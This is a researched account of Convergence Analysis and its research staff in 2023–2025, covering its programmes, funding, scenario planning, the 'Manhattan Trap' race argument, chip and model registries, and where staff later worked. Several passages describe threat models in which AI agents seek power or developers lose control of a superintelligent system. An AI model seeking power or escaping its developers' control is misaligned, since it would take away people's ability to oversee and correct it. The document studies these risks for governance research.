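# The research staff of Convergence Analysis, 2023–2025: their work and where they went

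## The institute and its staff from 2023 to 2025

Convergence Analysis is a small non-profit, founded by David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain, that studies how advanced AI might develop and how governments and companies should manage it. It is a tax-exempt charity with an address in Berkeley, California, though its staff worked from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Portugal. Its main concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nearly everything the staff wrote also uses two other terms. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A society could in principle have AGI for some time before its effects were large enough to count as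 TAI.

Convergence began as a research collaboration between its two founders, according to Kristoffersson and Deric Cheng's *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (2024). From 2017 to 2021 the pair worked with a changing group of collaborators, published some of their findings on the EA Forum and LessWrong (two online forums where much of the debate about AI risk takes place), and advised groups such as the investment firm Lionheart Ventures. The early work was abstract. Kristoffersson co-wrote essays on how people can do harm by sharing true information, and Shovelain co-wrote one on using vector fields to picture a person's preferences and make them consistent. Between 2021 and 2023 the founders turned the collaboration into an organization with employees. Their first chief operating officer, Harry Day, started in July 2022, and new authors, among them Elliot McKernon and Justin Bullock, began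 to appear on the posts in 2023.

### The relaunch and the three programmes

Kristoffersson and Cheng announced the new institute on 7 March 2024, with three programmes called Scenario Research, Governance Recommendations Research and AI Awareness. The first two were soon renamed AI Clarity and AI Governance. The three-part division followed a theory that research reduces risk by understanding the problem, describing concretely what people can do about it, and spreading the results.

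AI Clarity was based on scenario planning, which tests strategies against several plausible futures instead of one forecast. A researcher picks the parameters most likely to distinguish one future from another, such as how soon TAI arrives, combines them into scenarios, and then asks how each proposed strategy would fare in each. A strategy that works only if AI develops slowly is risky, because nobody knows how fast AI will develop. Kristoffersson and Cheng began with scenarios in which TAI arrives in fewer than 15 years. This connected the programme to work on AI timelines, which are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. It also led to work on theories of victory, which are explicit accounts of the end state in which AI's existential risk is low and of how to reach it.

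The case for AI Governance was more practical. Dozens of people had called for new AI policies, but few had worked out whether those policies were feasible, would reduce risk or would have bad side effects. The staff studied proposals such as a model registry, a government list on which developers must enter their most capable AI models. They also studied soft nationalization, by which they meant growing government control over AI companies through many policy tools, without public ownership. AI Awareness addressed the public through a book, a podcast and courses.

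According to Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* (March 2025), the staff published 20 articles in 2024, with over 170 pages from AI Clarity and over 300 from AI Governance, and made 23 podcast episodes. The page counts are easy to check, but the claims of influence, such as that the institute's recommendations entered the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, are the institute's own, and the review ends with a request for money. The institute also described its AI Scenarios Network, which had more than 30 experts, as the first cross-organisational coalition of researchers on AI scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that took part, confirmed that Convergence had founded the network and that members met regularly, but called it an informal study group.

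By early 2025 the institute's largest project was the AGI Social Contract, which Cheng led. It covered economic policy after AGI and grew out of Threshold 2030, a conference in Boston in October 2024. At the conference, 25 economists, forecasters and policy experts worked through three scenarios for AI's economic effects.

### The staff

Neither the institute's launch post nor its 2024 review gives job titles for Corin Katzke, Zershaaneh Qureshi, Cheng or McKernon, so the table below uses "research staff" as a description. The programme listed for each person is the one in which they did most of their work.

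| Person | Title or role | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| David Kristoffersson | Co-founder, chief executive | Whole institute |
| Justin Shovelain | Co-founder | Whole institute |
| Corin Katzke | Research staff | AI Clarity |
| Zershaaneh Qureshi | Research staff | AI Clarity |
| Deric Cheng | Research staff | AI Governance, then the AGI Social Contract |
| Elliot McKernon | Research staff | AI Governance, with some AI Clarity work |
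| Gwyn Glasser | Researcher, from 2024 | AI Governance |
| Justin Bullock | Senior researcher | AI Governance |
| Christopher DiCarlo | Senior researcher | AI Awareness |
| Harry Day | Chief operating officer, July 2022 to 2024 | Operations |
| Michael Keough | Head of operations, from 2024 | Operations |

The programmes were not strictly separate. At the launch, the institute listed *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which Bullock edited, under AI Awareness; a year later it counted the book as governance research. McKernon wrote about Chinese regulation and, with Qureshi, about a mathematical method for forecasting AI.

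In 2024, Day left, Keough took over operations, and Glasser joined as a researcher. Convergence Analysis did not give the months.

The institute's published staff counts for 2024 are inconsistent. Kristoffersson and Cheng announced a team of 10 in March 2024. A year later the institute reported that it had started 2024 with 8 people and grown to 9, with one departure and two arrivals. Neither document has an explanation for the difference. The two founders and Katzke, Qureshi, Cheng, McKernon, Bullock, DiCarlo and Day make nine people at the launch, one more than the later count of 8. Day's departure and the arrival of Keough and Glasser bring the total to ten, again one more than the count of 9. The later figures therefore probably omit one of these people throughout, perhaps someone part-time or on contract, while the launch figure includes a tenth person who is not named in either document.

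That person may have worked on something else. The same charity housed other projects, and Impala's *Convergence Analysis*, a summary of its tax filing, lists programme spending for 2023 of $284,500 on existential risk strategy, $113,600 on modelling cooperation between AI developers, and $86,400 on technologies for defence against pandemics. The last two items, about two-fifths of the total, were for work outside the three programmes. Whoever did that work could easily be in one headcount and missing from another, though the filing summary doesn't prove this.

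Mateusz Bagiński, who wrote the essay *Bounded AI might be viable* (6 March 2025), is best described as a contributor whose formal status is undocumented. His full name appears beside Shovelain's on the LessWrong topic page that McKernon (2023) set up for the institute. In the essay's opening note, Bagiński explained that he did the work at Convergence, wrote the text and had most of the ideas, and that Shovelain helped him think them through. "At Convergence" suggests a position of some kind but does not establish that he was on staff. The institute reported no such hire for 2024, and outsiders did write with its staff. The law professor Gillian Hadfield collaborated on the report about model registries, and Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures collaborated on an analysis of governance strategies.

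The essay is the last piece of research with Shovelain's name on the institute's LessWrong page. Bagiński proposed that if neither a pause in AI development nor a full technical solution to AI safety is likely in time, developers could build "bounded" systems, strong enough in one domain to deliver large benefits and too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs needs to know chemistry and how to design experiments, but it does not need to be good at persuading people or at copying itself to other computers. Developers would need to specify how large a system's effects can be inside and outside its domain, and how easily people can interrupt those effects in each case. The proposal depends on the conjecture that dangerous and useful abilities can be kept separate. As evidence, Bagiński pointed to the uneven abilities of models in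 early 2025, such as OpenAI's o1, which could answer doctoral-level questions but failed to play noughts and crosses optimally. This is weak support for a claim about later models, and he acknowledged that their abilities might become more even, in which case developers would have to create the separation deliberately. He also excluded domains that people understand poorly and where mistakes could be very harmful, such as automating AI safety research as a whole.

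### Money

The institute budgeted $950,000 for 2024. Salaries and associated costs took $768,000, the Threshold 2030 conference $77,000 and travel $25,000. The remaining $80,000 included $40,000 to publicise DiCarlo's book and $15,000 for offices.

It raised about $800,000 in the same year, so it spent more than came in. The sources were:

| Source of funds, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commitments from earlier funders | $300,000 |
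| Future of Life Institute, grant on concentration of power | $280,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $87,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, for Threshold 2030 | $77,000 |
| New individual donations | $50,000 |

Both named funders support work on existential risk. The funding mix was fragile. Commitments from earlier years made up $300,000, leaving roughly $494,000 in new money. The Future of Life Institute supplied $357,000 of that, or 72 percent, including a conference grant that exactly covered the cost of the conference. Excluding that grant and the conference's cost, new funding was $417,000 and costs were $873,000.

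Convergence Analysis planned to spend $875,000 in 2025, including $825,000 for salaries and associated costs. Individual donors gave $200,000 in January and February, but the institute still expected to run out of money in June 2025. It needed $440,000 to reach the end of the year and asked for a further $440,000 as a six-month reserve. Together, the two sums would have kept nine people at work into July 2026. The institute also described two larger plans, one of $1.85 million with five new staff and one of $4.15 million with eleven. If the appeal fell short, it could cut little except staff or their pay, because salaries and related costs made up 94 percent of the budget.

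### After June 2025

There is no record of whether the appeal succeeded. In May 2026, the newest post on Kristoffersson's LessWrong page was still the Impact Review, and the page had no report of later fundraising and no notice of closure. The newest entry on LessWrong's topic page for the institute, *Convergence Analysis (org)* (2023), was Cheng's essay *Forging A New AGI Social Contract*, from 10 April 2025. The page listed five pieces from January to April 2025 and none from the next thirteen months. The list is incomplete, since it lacks even the Impact Review, but a team of nine working at its earlier pace would probably have had some later work listed there.

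There is little evidence that the institute remained active. The donation platform Every.org still had a page for the charity, Convergence Analysis, in December 2025, and Kristoffersson still appeared as chief executive on his forum profile in April 2026, but a charity can keep both long after it stops paying staff. The lack of forum posts and the expected end of funds are consistent with an institute that shrank sharply or stopped research in the middle of 2025, and also with one that kept working without posting to the forums.

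The institute had considered changing its approach before it ran short of money. One of its projects for 2025, "AGI is Near", was based on the idea that AGI might arrive within five years and that ordinary academic research, advocacy and think-tank work might then no longer be effective. The institute also planned a book tour from May, an anthology on the AGI Social Contract, and projects for junior researchers.

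### How to date a departure

Without departure announcements, the date a researcher left has to be estimated. The move probably happened between their last publication under the Convergence name and the earliest dated page that shows them in their next post, such as a staff announcement or an article with the new affiliation in the byline.

The date of a researcher's last publication and the date on the page for their new job can both mislead. The institute's staff did the research for its report on training data attribution (methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to the data that shaped it) in June 2024, but posted the report to LessWrong on 22 January 2025. If someone who worked on it had left in September, using the publication date would have put their departure months too late. The page for a new job may go up before the person starts or well after. Some people also hold two posts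 at once, so a new affiliation doesn't always mean they have left.

Profiles are worse evidence than publications because they are often undated and their owners forget to update them. The Org's *Harry Day*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, still listed Day as secretary and treasurer of Convergence in October 2025, although he had left as chief operating officer the year before. The entry may be out of date, or Day may have kept a seat on the board after leaving the staff, since a charity's board members often hold those two offices.

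A gap in publications does not prove that someone has left. The institute's LessWrong page has nothing dated between 9 May 2022 and 19 April 2023, but Convergence was building its team in those months, and Day started work there in July 2022. A new web address does not prove a departure either. Cheng's essay of April 2025 linked to a separate newsletter for the AGI Social Contract a month after the institute had described that project as its largest current initiative.

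## Corin Katzke and Zershaaneh Qureshi: scenarios, strategy and AI timelines

Katzke and Qureshi wrote much of AI Clarity's research. He worked mainly on strategy and she worked mainly on timelines. Both started from the view that nobody can predict AI well enough to rely on a single forecast. Katzke described the alternative in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (February 2024), a post for Convergence Analysis. As evidence that AI is hard to predict, he cited a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, debated existential risks for months and still disagreed about AI. He also cited a large survey of AI researchers in which the answers changed with the wording of the questions.

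### How the method works

Scenario planning begins with choosing parameters. Katzke listed the time until transformative AI (TAI), how suddenly it arrives, and how hard it is to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

Katzke's small example has nine scenarios. They combine three timelines from the economist Anton Korinek (AGI in about 5 years, AGI in about 20 years, and business as usual) with three levels of difficulty for technical safety from the AI company Anthropic (optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic). On timelines alone, 20 years looks better than 5, because society has longer to prepare. But if safety turns out to be easy, TAI might do more good than harm, and an earlier arrival could be better. Slowing AI down would therefore help in the pessimistic scenarios but could do harm in the optimistic ones.

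The number of scenarios grows quickly with the number of parameters, and Katzke put the limit for reasoning through them by hand at four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield, whose study of European competition law he discussed, had 486 combinations, so they mostly examined one parameter at a time and missed interactions between parameters. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used software to find four typical clusters. Katzke thought predictions based on such clusters could be only as good as the expert forecasts behind them.

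One reader of the post disagreed, arguing that experts may disagree about when AGI will arrive but still agree about how one development leads to another, so the clusters could be more accurate than the forecasts. Katzke accepted this in principle, but replied that 14 parameters have 91 pairwise relationships, that experts might not agree on enough of them, and that the wording of questions could distort those answers too. This is a good reply about large models, but small grids also have a weakness, because their results depend so much on which two or three parameters the researcher picks.

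*AI Clarity*, published in May 2024 by Bullock, Katzke, Qureshi and Kristoffersson, turned the method into a research plan. They would first collect published scenarios and separate those that end in catastrophe from those that avoid it. They would then add their own scenarios and recommend the strategies that best reduced existential risk in all the plausible ones. They gave priority to scenarios in which TAI arrives within about ten years, because society would have little time to adapt. They also worried that a detailed description of a fast route to TAI could help someone follow it, so they planned to publish general findings and hold back technical details.

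McKernon and Bullock had already explained in a March post why scenario planners should focus on TAI. The AI Scenarios Network, a study group that Convergence founded, shared the approach with researchers outside the institute.

### Katzke on AI agents and theories of victory

Katzke applied the method to a single question in *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* (April 2024). Many arguments that AI poses an existential risk depend on two assumptions. The first is that advanced AI will be an agent, a system that makes and carries out plans to achieve goals. The second is that such an agent will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Katzke examined the two assumptions separately.

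The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had argued that an agent with randomly chosen goals would have only a slight bias towards actions that keep its options open, far short of trying to take over the world. Katzke answered that the goals wouldn't be random, because developers would build systems to pursue the kinds of goals people have and would train them on text written by people. Power is useful for many human goals. But he also pointed out that a very capable system might be a "messy" agent, a bundle of habits and rules of thumb that works very well on familiar tasks and never seeks power. He also considered Eric Drexler's proposal that superintelligence could consist of many narrow services, such as translation, with no single agent in charge.

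This left four scenarios, each with its own strategy:

| | AI agents seek power by default | AI agents do not seek power by default |
|---|---|---|
| **TAI is an agent by default** | Don't build TAI | Treat AIs as collaborators, and perhaps as beings with moral status; concentrate on other risks |
| **TAI is not an agent by default** | Don't build agents; use AI services to develop defences against them quickly | Treat AIs as tools; concentrate on risks such as misuse |

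Katzke called the scenarios speculative and gave no probabilities. By October 2026, AI coding agents had a crucial role in AI engineering, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observed in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). That makes the bottom row less likely, though agents that do bounded programming tasks are still compatible with Drexler's picture. The agents' role is much weaker evidence about which column is right.

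"Don't build TAI" is a goal more than a plan, and in June 2024 Katzke and Bullock took up the question of plans in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*. They wanted such a theory to hold up across a range of scenarios, according to notes by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. They discussed three theories:

- **Moratorium:** governments agree to stop the development of dangerously advanced AI.
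- **AI Leviathan:** a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, has enough power to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe.
- **Defensive acceleration:** people develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones.

Katzke had already suggested in February that a theory of victory should keep reducing the risk over time. A constant 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year compounds to about 63 percent over a century. A reader objected that a constant risk is fine if it is low enough, say one expected catastrophe in many millions of years, and Katzke agreed. Even so, accumulating risk is a problem for a moratorium, which governments would have to maintain for a very long time. Another reader saw a different weakness in defensive acceleration, arguing that attackers always have the advantage in software because anyone with enough time and resources can break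 into any network.

BlueDot Impact lists the post as optional reading in *Visions of Victory*, part of a course on AI governance. In December 2024 Katzke and Bullock returned to the subject with Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures. They compared cooperative development, a drive by one coalition for strategic advantage, and a global moratorium, and found that the best choice depended on how soon TAI would arrive and how hard it would be to align. Their paper came closer than Katzke's others to carrying out the whole method. He also co-wrote the institute's work on soft nationalization and a paper on the US government's preparedness for AI emergencies.

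### The Manhattan Trap

The drive for strategic advantage was the subject of Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, which they finished in December 2024 and published the next month. Gideon Futerman was at the University of Oxford. They wrote about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and about the idea that the United States must develop it before China does. A congressional commission had just recommended a programme to develop AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman accepted the assumptions behind the race and tried to show that it fails on its own terms:

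1. ASI would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it requires ASI to defeat nuclear deterrence.
2. States understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.
3. A rival would therefore see an ASI project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it.
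4. A state that avoided war could still lose control of its ASI. A sudden jump leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a system that can defeat any army is also a mortal danger to its makers.
5. A state that kept control would give a few people decisive power over everyone else in the country. An American victory could therefore end American democracy.
6. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds ASI, and should race only if it expects the other to race.

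Katzke and Futerman considered three ways to avoid the danger of war. Rivals might not realise what ASI could do, but then the United States would have no race to win. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous amounts of energy and equipment, and even the original Manhattan Project had spies. China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to risk slowing down for safety.

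Point 6 describes a trust dilemma, in which each side does better by copying the other, so both mutual restraint and a mutual race are stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman's example has payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for a state that holds back alone. (Their table fits this description only if the first number in each cell is the column player's. In the usual order, restraint would always be best and there would be no dilemma.) If the rival holds back with probability q, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. The numbers are only an illustration, but they explain why Katzke and Futerman thought that inspections could be far from perfect and still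 prevent a race.

The argument is most vulnerable at the payoff for racing alone. If it were 12 instead of 2, the same game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out where the boundary lies. In their model, A is the value of developing AGI first, B is the value of coming second, x is the chance that a cautious country still beats a hasty one, and c is the harm both suffer if either hurries. Hurrying while the rival is cautious raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

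(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

which means that the expected gain from hurrying is greater than the harm. Abraham and colleagues offered the model as a complement to earlier work, including Katzke and Futerman's, but it is also the best basis for an objection. A decisive military advantage makes A − B very large. Katzke and Futerman replied in effect that it makes c very large too, but they took no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they could not show that c is larger.

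Much of their argument depends on the second premise. A state that wants only to survive gains little from dominating a rival that is already holding back, so even a modest risk of disaster is a reason not to race. But some advocates of the race want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman themselves quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hoped for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of American dominance after the Soviet collapse. Leaders who think like that could value winning alone more than mutual restraint, in which case they would not face a trust dilemma.

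*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts both possibilities into one model. With the paper's setting for low technological uncertainty, its formulas give two thresholds for a winner-takes-all contest between evenly matched states in which a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. When the states are unequal, a fourth case is possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

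Anyone who takes extinction seriously would put its cost far above nine times the value of winning, so the model supports Katzke and Futerman if governments believe in the danger. But Roussel and colleagues assumed that both governments see the same cost, which may not be true. Two of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and another, Leonard Dung, co-wrote the article with Rendall. The papers that build on *The Manhattan Trap* are therefore less independent of one another than they appear.

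Even in a trust dilemma, each state must be able to see what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman expected an ASI project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. They acknowledged that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make it harder to detect. Readers objected that ordinary commercial AI could improve step by step until it became superintelligent, yielding useful products along the way. The coding agents of 2026 are evidence for this objection, since ordinary businesses use the same tools that speed up AI research. Rendall and colleagues, who agree that a race would be disastrous, also warned that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

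*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version for general readers published in AI Frontiers, ended by calling for talks between the United States and China and, later, an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Talks on AI had begun by September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, though nothing connects them to the article.

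### Qureshi on timelines

In a March 2024 review, Qureshi compared recent predictions of when transformative AI would arrive and looked closely at two quantitative models, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one by the research group Epoch. Most of the median predictions were 10 to 40 years away. She was cautious about this agreement because forecasters read and copy one another, but she thought it was strong enough to justify serious preparation for short timelines.

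With McKernon, she also explained the mathematics of Epoch's model, the Direct Approach. A language model's predictions of human text improve in a regular way as developers use more computing power to train it. Epoch used this pattern to estimate how much computing power a model would need before a judge could no longer tell a long passage of its writing, such as a scientific paper, from a person's. A model that passed this test could presumably do the intellectual work behind such a paper. The estimate is best read as an upper limit, because a system might do the work well without imitating human writing so closely.

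Her longest work on the subject, *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (February 2025), describes seven pathways by which TAI could arrive by 2035. It identifies two mechanisms that could bring TAI quickly. One is compute scaling, in which developers get better systems by training them with more computing power. The other is recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to develop better AI systems, which then help even more.

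The evidence from 2026 is strongest for the beginning of recursive improvement. Rendall and colleagues wrote that its early stages were arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents. They also described how the two mechanisms can reinforce each other, since AI can help design better chips and produce more of them, and better AI attracts investment that pays for more computing power. This makes it hard to attribute recent progress to just one mechanism. How far the loop will go is also uncertain. Coding agents can speed up programming while factories, power supplies and slow experiments still limit the overall pace.

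Expectations have moved towards Qureshi's date of 2035. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues reported that by late 2026 many people expected AGI within a decade. But Qureshi had described what could happen by 2035, not predicted it, and four months later she published an article about why AGI might still be decades away.

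### Where they went

Qureshi wrote that article for her next employer, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that address major global problems. In *Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast*, Qureshi (2026) wrote that she studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford, worked for three years in the water industry, mostly on desalination, and moved to AI risk in late 2023. She spent about a year on AI timelines before she joined 80,000 Hours as a researcher and writer.

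She didn't say which month she moved. Her first article there appeared in June 2025, and Convergence reported only one departure in 2024, which was probably Day's. So she most likely moved in the first half of 2025, and may have left before *Pathways* came out in February.

Qureshi's author page at 80,000 Hours listed 12 pieces by July 2026. The main written ones are guides to risks from power-seeking AI (July 2025), using AI to improve society's decisions (September 2025), and how AI could create the world's biggest problems (February 2026). The guide to power-seeking AI covers the same threat that Katzke had analysed in 2024. In her first podcast episode, in December 2025, Qureshi interviewed Andreas Mogensen about what people owe to AI systems that lack consciousness. She had hosted four more episodes by July 2026, including interviews with Rose Hadshar on automation and political power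 and Sneha Revanur on the campaign for AI safety laws in the United States.

Katzke's move is harder to date because he had two jobs at once. He also wrote for the AI risk newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco. His author page on the EA Forum, *Corin Katzke*, lists 12 issues of the newsletter between October 2023 and July 2024. It also lists five Convergence posts from February to June 2024, including an April Fools' survey of "malicious actors" that Qureshi posted. He was writing for CAIS four months before his first Convergence post on the forum and continued while he wrote most of his AI Clarity work, so CAIS was not the job he left Convergence for.

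Katzke still gave Convergence as his affiliation on *The Manhattan Trap* in December 2024, and no later document lists him there. He then went to Harvard Law School. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes him in an undated profile, *Corin Katzke*, as a summer research fellow about to start his second year at Harvard. The profile mentions his earlier work at CAIS but not at Convergence. The fellowship was most likely in summer 2026, since a 2025 fellowship would mean he was already a full-time law student when he finished *The Manhattan Trap*. His interests at LawAI included national security law, the resilience of democracies, and "law-following AI", the idea that developers should build AI systems to obey the law even when users tell them not to.

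## Deric Cheng, Elliot McKernon and Gwyn Glasser: regulation and the economics of AI

Cheng led the AI Governance programme, which studied what governments already required of AI companies and which new rules they could enforce. These questions were more immediate than those in Katzke's strategy papers, which were about which government actions would suit which future. Cheng had studied computer science at Princeton, built prototypes at Google, and been an early engineer at Alchemy, which makes software infrastructure for blockchains. McKernon, whose title was writer-researcher, had a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Manchester and had been a science writer since 2020. Glasser joined them in 2024.

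### Where governments regulate AI

In *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*, Cheng and McKernon (2024) compared the rules in force in the United States, the European Union and China in May 2024. They covered nine topics: the structure of regulation, evaluations of AI models, model registries, incident reporting, open-source models, cybersecurity, discrimination, disclosure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. For each topic they explained the problem, summarised the legal texts and said what they expected over the next one to five years. BlueDot Impact added the report to its course on AI governance. According to Convergence Analysis, the report had more readers than anything else the institute published in 2024.

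Their most useful finding was that the United States had chosen chips as its "point of regulation", the place in the supply chain where a government applies its rules. It had almost no binding rules on the design or sale of AI models. American companies held about 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government could limit China's access by regulating a few exporters. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had done this since October 2022.

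The EU's AI Act regulates the organisations that put AI systems on the market. It sorts systems into four levels of risk, bans the riskiest, and sets strict requirements for those used in areas such as education and hiring. Fines can reach 7 percent of a company's global turnover. China regulated algorithms one type at a time, with rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Companies had to enter many of these algorithms in a national registry within ten days of launch.

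Cheng and McKernon connected these choices to what each government wanted: an advantage over China for the US, protection of citizens' rights for the EU, and social control for China. They also pointed out that governments regulate where they have leverage, which explains the American choice at least as well. A government pursuing national security has reasons to control models too, once it can.

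They underestimated American regulation when they called the export controls the only binding US action, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required developers to report models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They warned that a new president can easily reverse an executive order, and Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

### Two proposals for registries

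Cheng and his colleagues proposed a registry for chips and another for models, reasoning that a government needs to know what exists and who has it before it can write sensible rules. Neither registry would itself restrict what anyone may build.

| | Chip registry (April 2024) | Model registry (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who registers** | Companies that make or sell high-end AI chips, and later owners who pass them on | Developers of the most capable AI models |
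| **When** | At manufacture and at each transfer | Before public release, with updates twice a year |
| **Who runs it** | BIS | An agency of each national government |
| **Main penalty** | For foreign companies, loss of access to American suppliers | Loss of business customers, who may use only registered models |

Cheng set out the first proposal in Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*. Registering new chips would be fairly easy, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market and BIS would have to deal with only two or three companies. Tracking the chips afterwards would be much harder. American law already requires companies to report transfers of military technology, but it had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. Cheng proposed extending the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which gives the US authority over some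 foreign goods made with American technology. He expected allies to object that this was surveillance and overreach.

He also expected a registry to reduce chip smuggling almost immediately. But smuggling mostly happens after the first sale, when a reseller or a shell company passes the chips on, so the main benefit depends on the part of the proposal that is hardest to put into practice. Cheng thought an executive order was the most likely route because Congress was gridlocked, though BIS was short of money and an order could not give it more. He also considered enforcing the registry with security features built into the chips, but concluded that they would be difficult to implement and that people could probably bypass them.

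For models, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out the details much more fully. Cheng and Gillian Hadfield were the other two authors. In their example, a developer must register any model that meets at least one of four conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).
- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
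- It uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time, parameters being the numbers that training adjusts.
- Its training took at least 10²³ operations, and either the data came mainly from a high-risk field or the model has shown that it can make dangerous work in such a field easier. The fields include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

McKernon and colleagues chose the thresholds to exclude every model released before 2024 and include the next generation. The first three conditions measure the inputs to a model rather than its abilities. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so fixed thresholds gradually miss more of the models that matter. McKernon and colleagues knew this and wanted regular revisions. The fourth condition is partly about ability and would probably hold up better, but it needs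 reliable tests of dangerous abilities, and they judged the tests of 2024 inadequate.

A developer would report, among other things, the model's size, its training data, the computing power used, its security, any test results, and how the company monitors it after release. Similar models could share an entry as a "family". OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, first appeared as eight models and had at least fifty versions by 2024. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the rest of its family by about 20 percent in size, computing power, data or some dangerous ability. To stop developers from putting all their models into one family, any stricter requirement on one member would apply to all.

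The enforcement mechanism is the most original part. The government would publish a searchable list of registered models and fine businesses that used an unregistered model above the thresholds. McKernon and colleagues compared this to the rule that American pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. Developers who failed to register could also have to pay a share of their annual turnover, but the main pressure would come from customers. This needs fewer inspectors than direct enforcement, but it gives the government less leverage over developers who give a model away, since they have no sales to lose, and none over those who keep a model for internal use.

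McKernon and colleagues asked for registration only before public release, which also leaves a gap for models used internally before then. They chose this timing because many experimental models never reach the public and early information would be unreliable. They accepted that a model could do harm sooner, for example if someone stole it or its developers lost control of it during testing, and they wanted governments eventually to look at models during development. They also left out licences and mandatory safety standards because they thought nobody yet knew enough to write good ones.

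Cheng wrote the institute's report on training data attribution, the practice of tracing a model's behaviour to the data that caused it, with Bullock and Kristoffersson. Registering the data's origin does not explain this link. They assessed whether developers were likely to adopt attribution methods and how useful the methods could be for safety and governance. The Future of Life Foundation had commissioned the original research.

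### What became of the proposals

Convergence Analysis wrote in its 2024 review that its advice to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "directly informed" a proposed rule on reporting by AI developers, and that the model registry report had influenced American regulation through this consultation. BIS (2024) published the proposal on 11 September. McKernon and colleagues discussed it in their report, so the finished report cannot have shaped the proposal. The staff may have shared drafts or advice with BIS before 11 September. They may also have sent comments before the 11 October deadline, but those could have affected only a final version of the rule.

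The two plans also differed on how often developers should report. BIS wanted reports every quarter, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. McKernon and colleagues thought this would put constant pressure on developers for little extra information. BIS had relied mainly on Biden's executive order for its authority, and it had issued no final rule when Trump revoked the order.

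The claim about Europe is harder to assess. The institute said the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had adopted specific language from its recommendations, but it did not quote that language. The code was still a draft then, and the final version came out in July 2025. Many other groups also sent recommendations, so even a close match in wording would be weak evidence unless the phrase was distinctive.

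The third claim is more modest. Cheng's chip report led to a joint proposal with researchers from RAND and two other think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute said that the proposal reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 through Michael McCaul, then the chairman, and was "ultimately tabled", which in American usage means shelved. That admission suggests the institute was not trying to exaggerate. But CNAS (2024) had already recommended a chip registry with random inspections in comments to BIS in February, before Cheng's report appeared on 12 April. His contribution was probably to work out how such a registry could operate.

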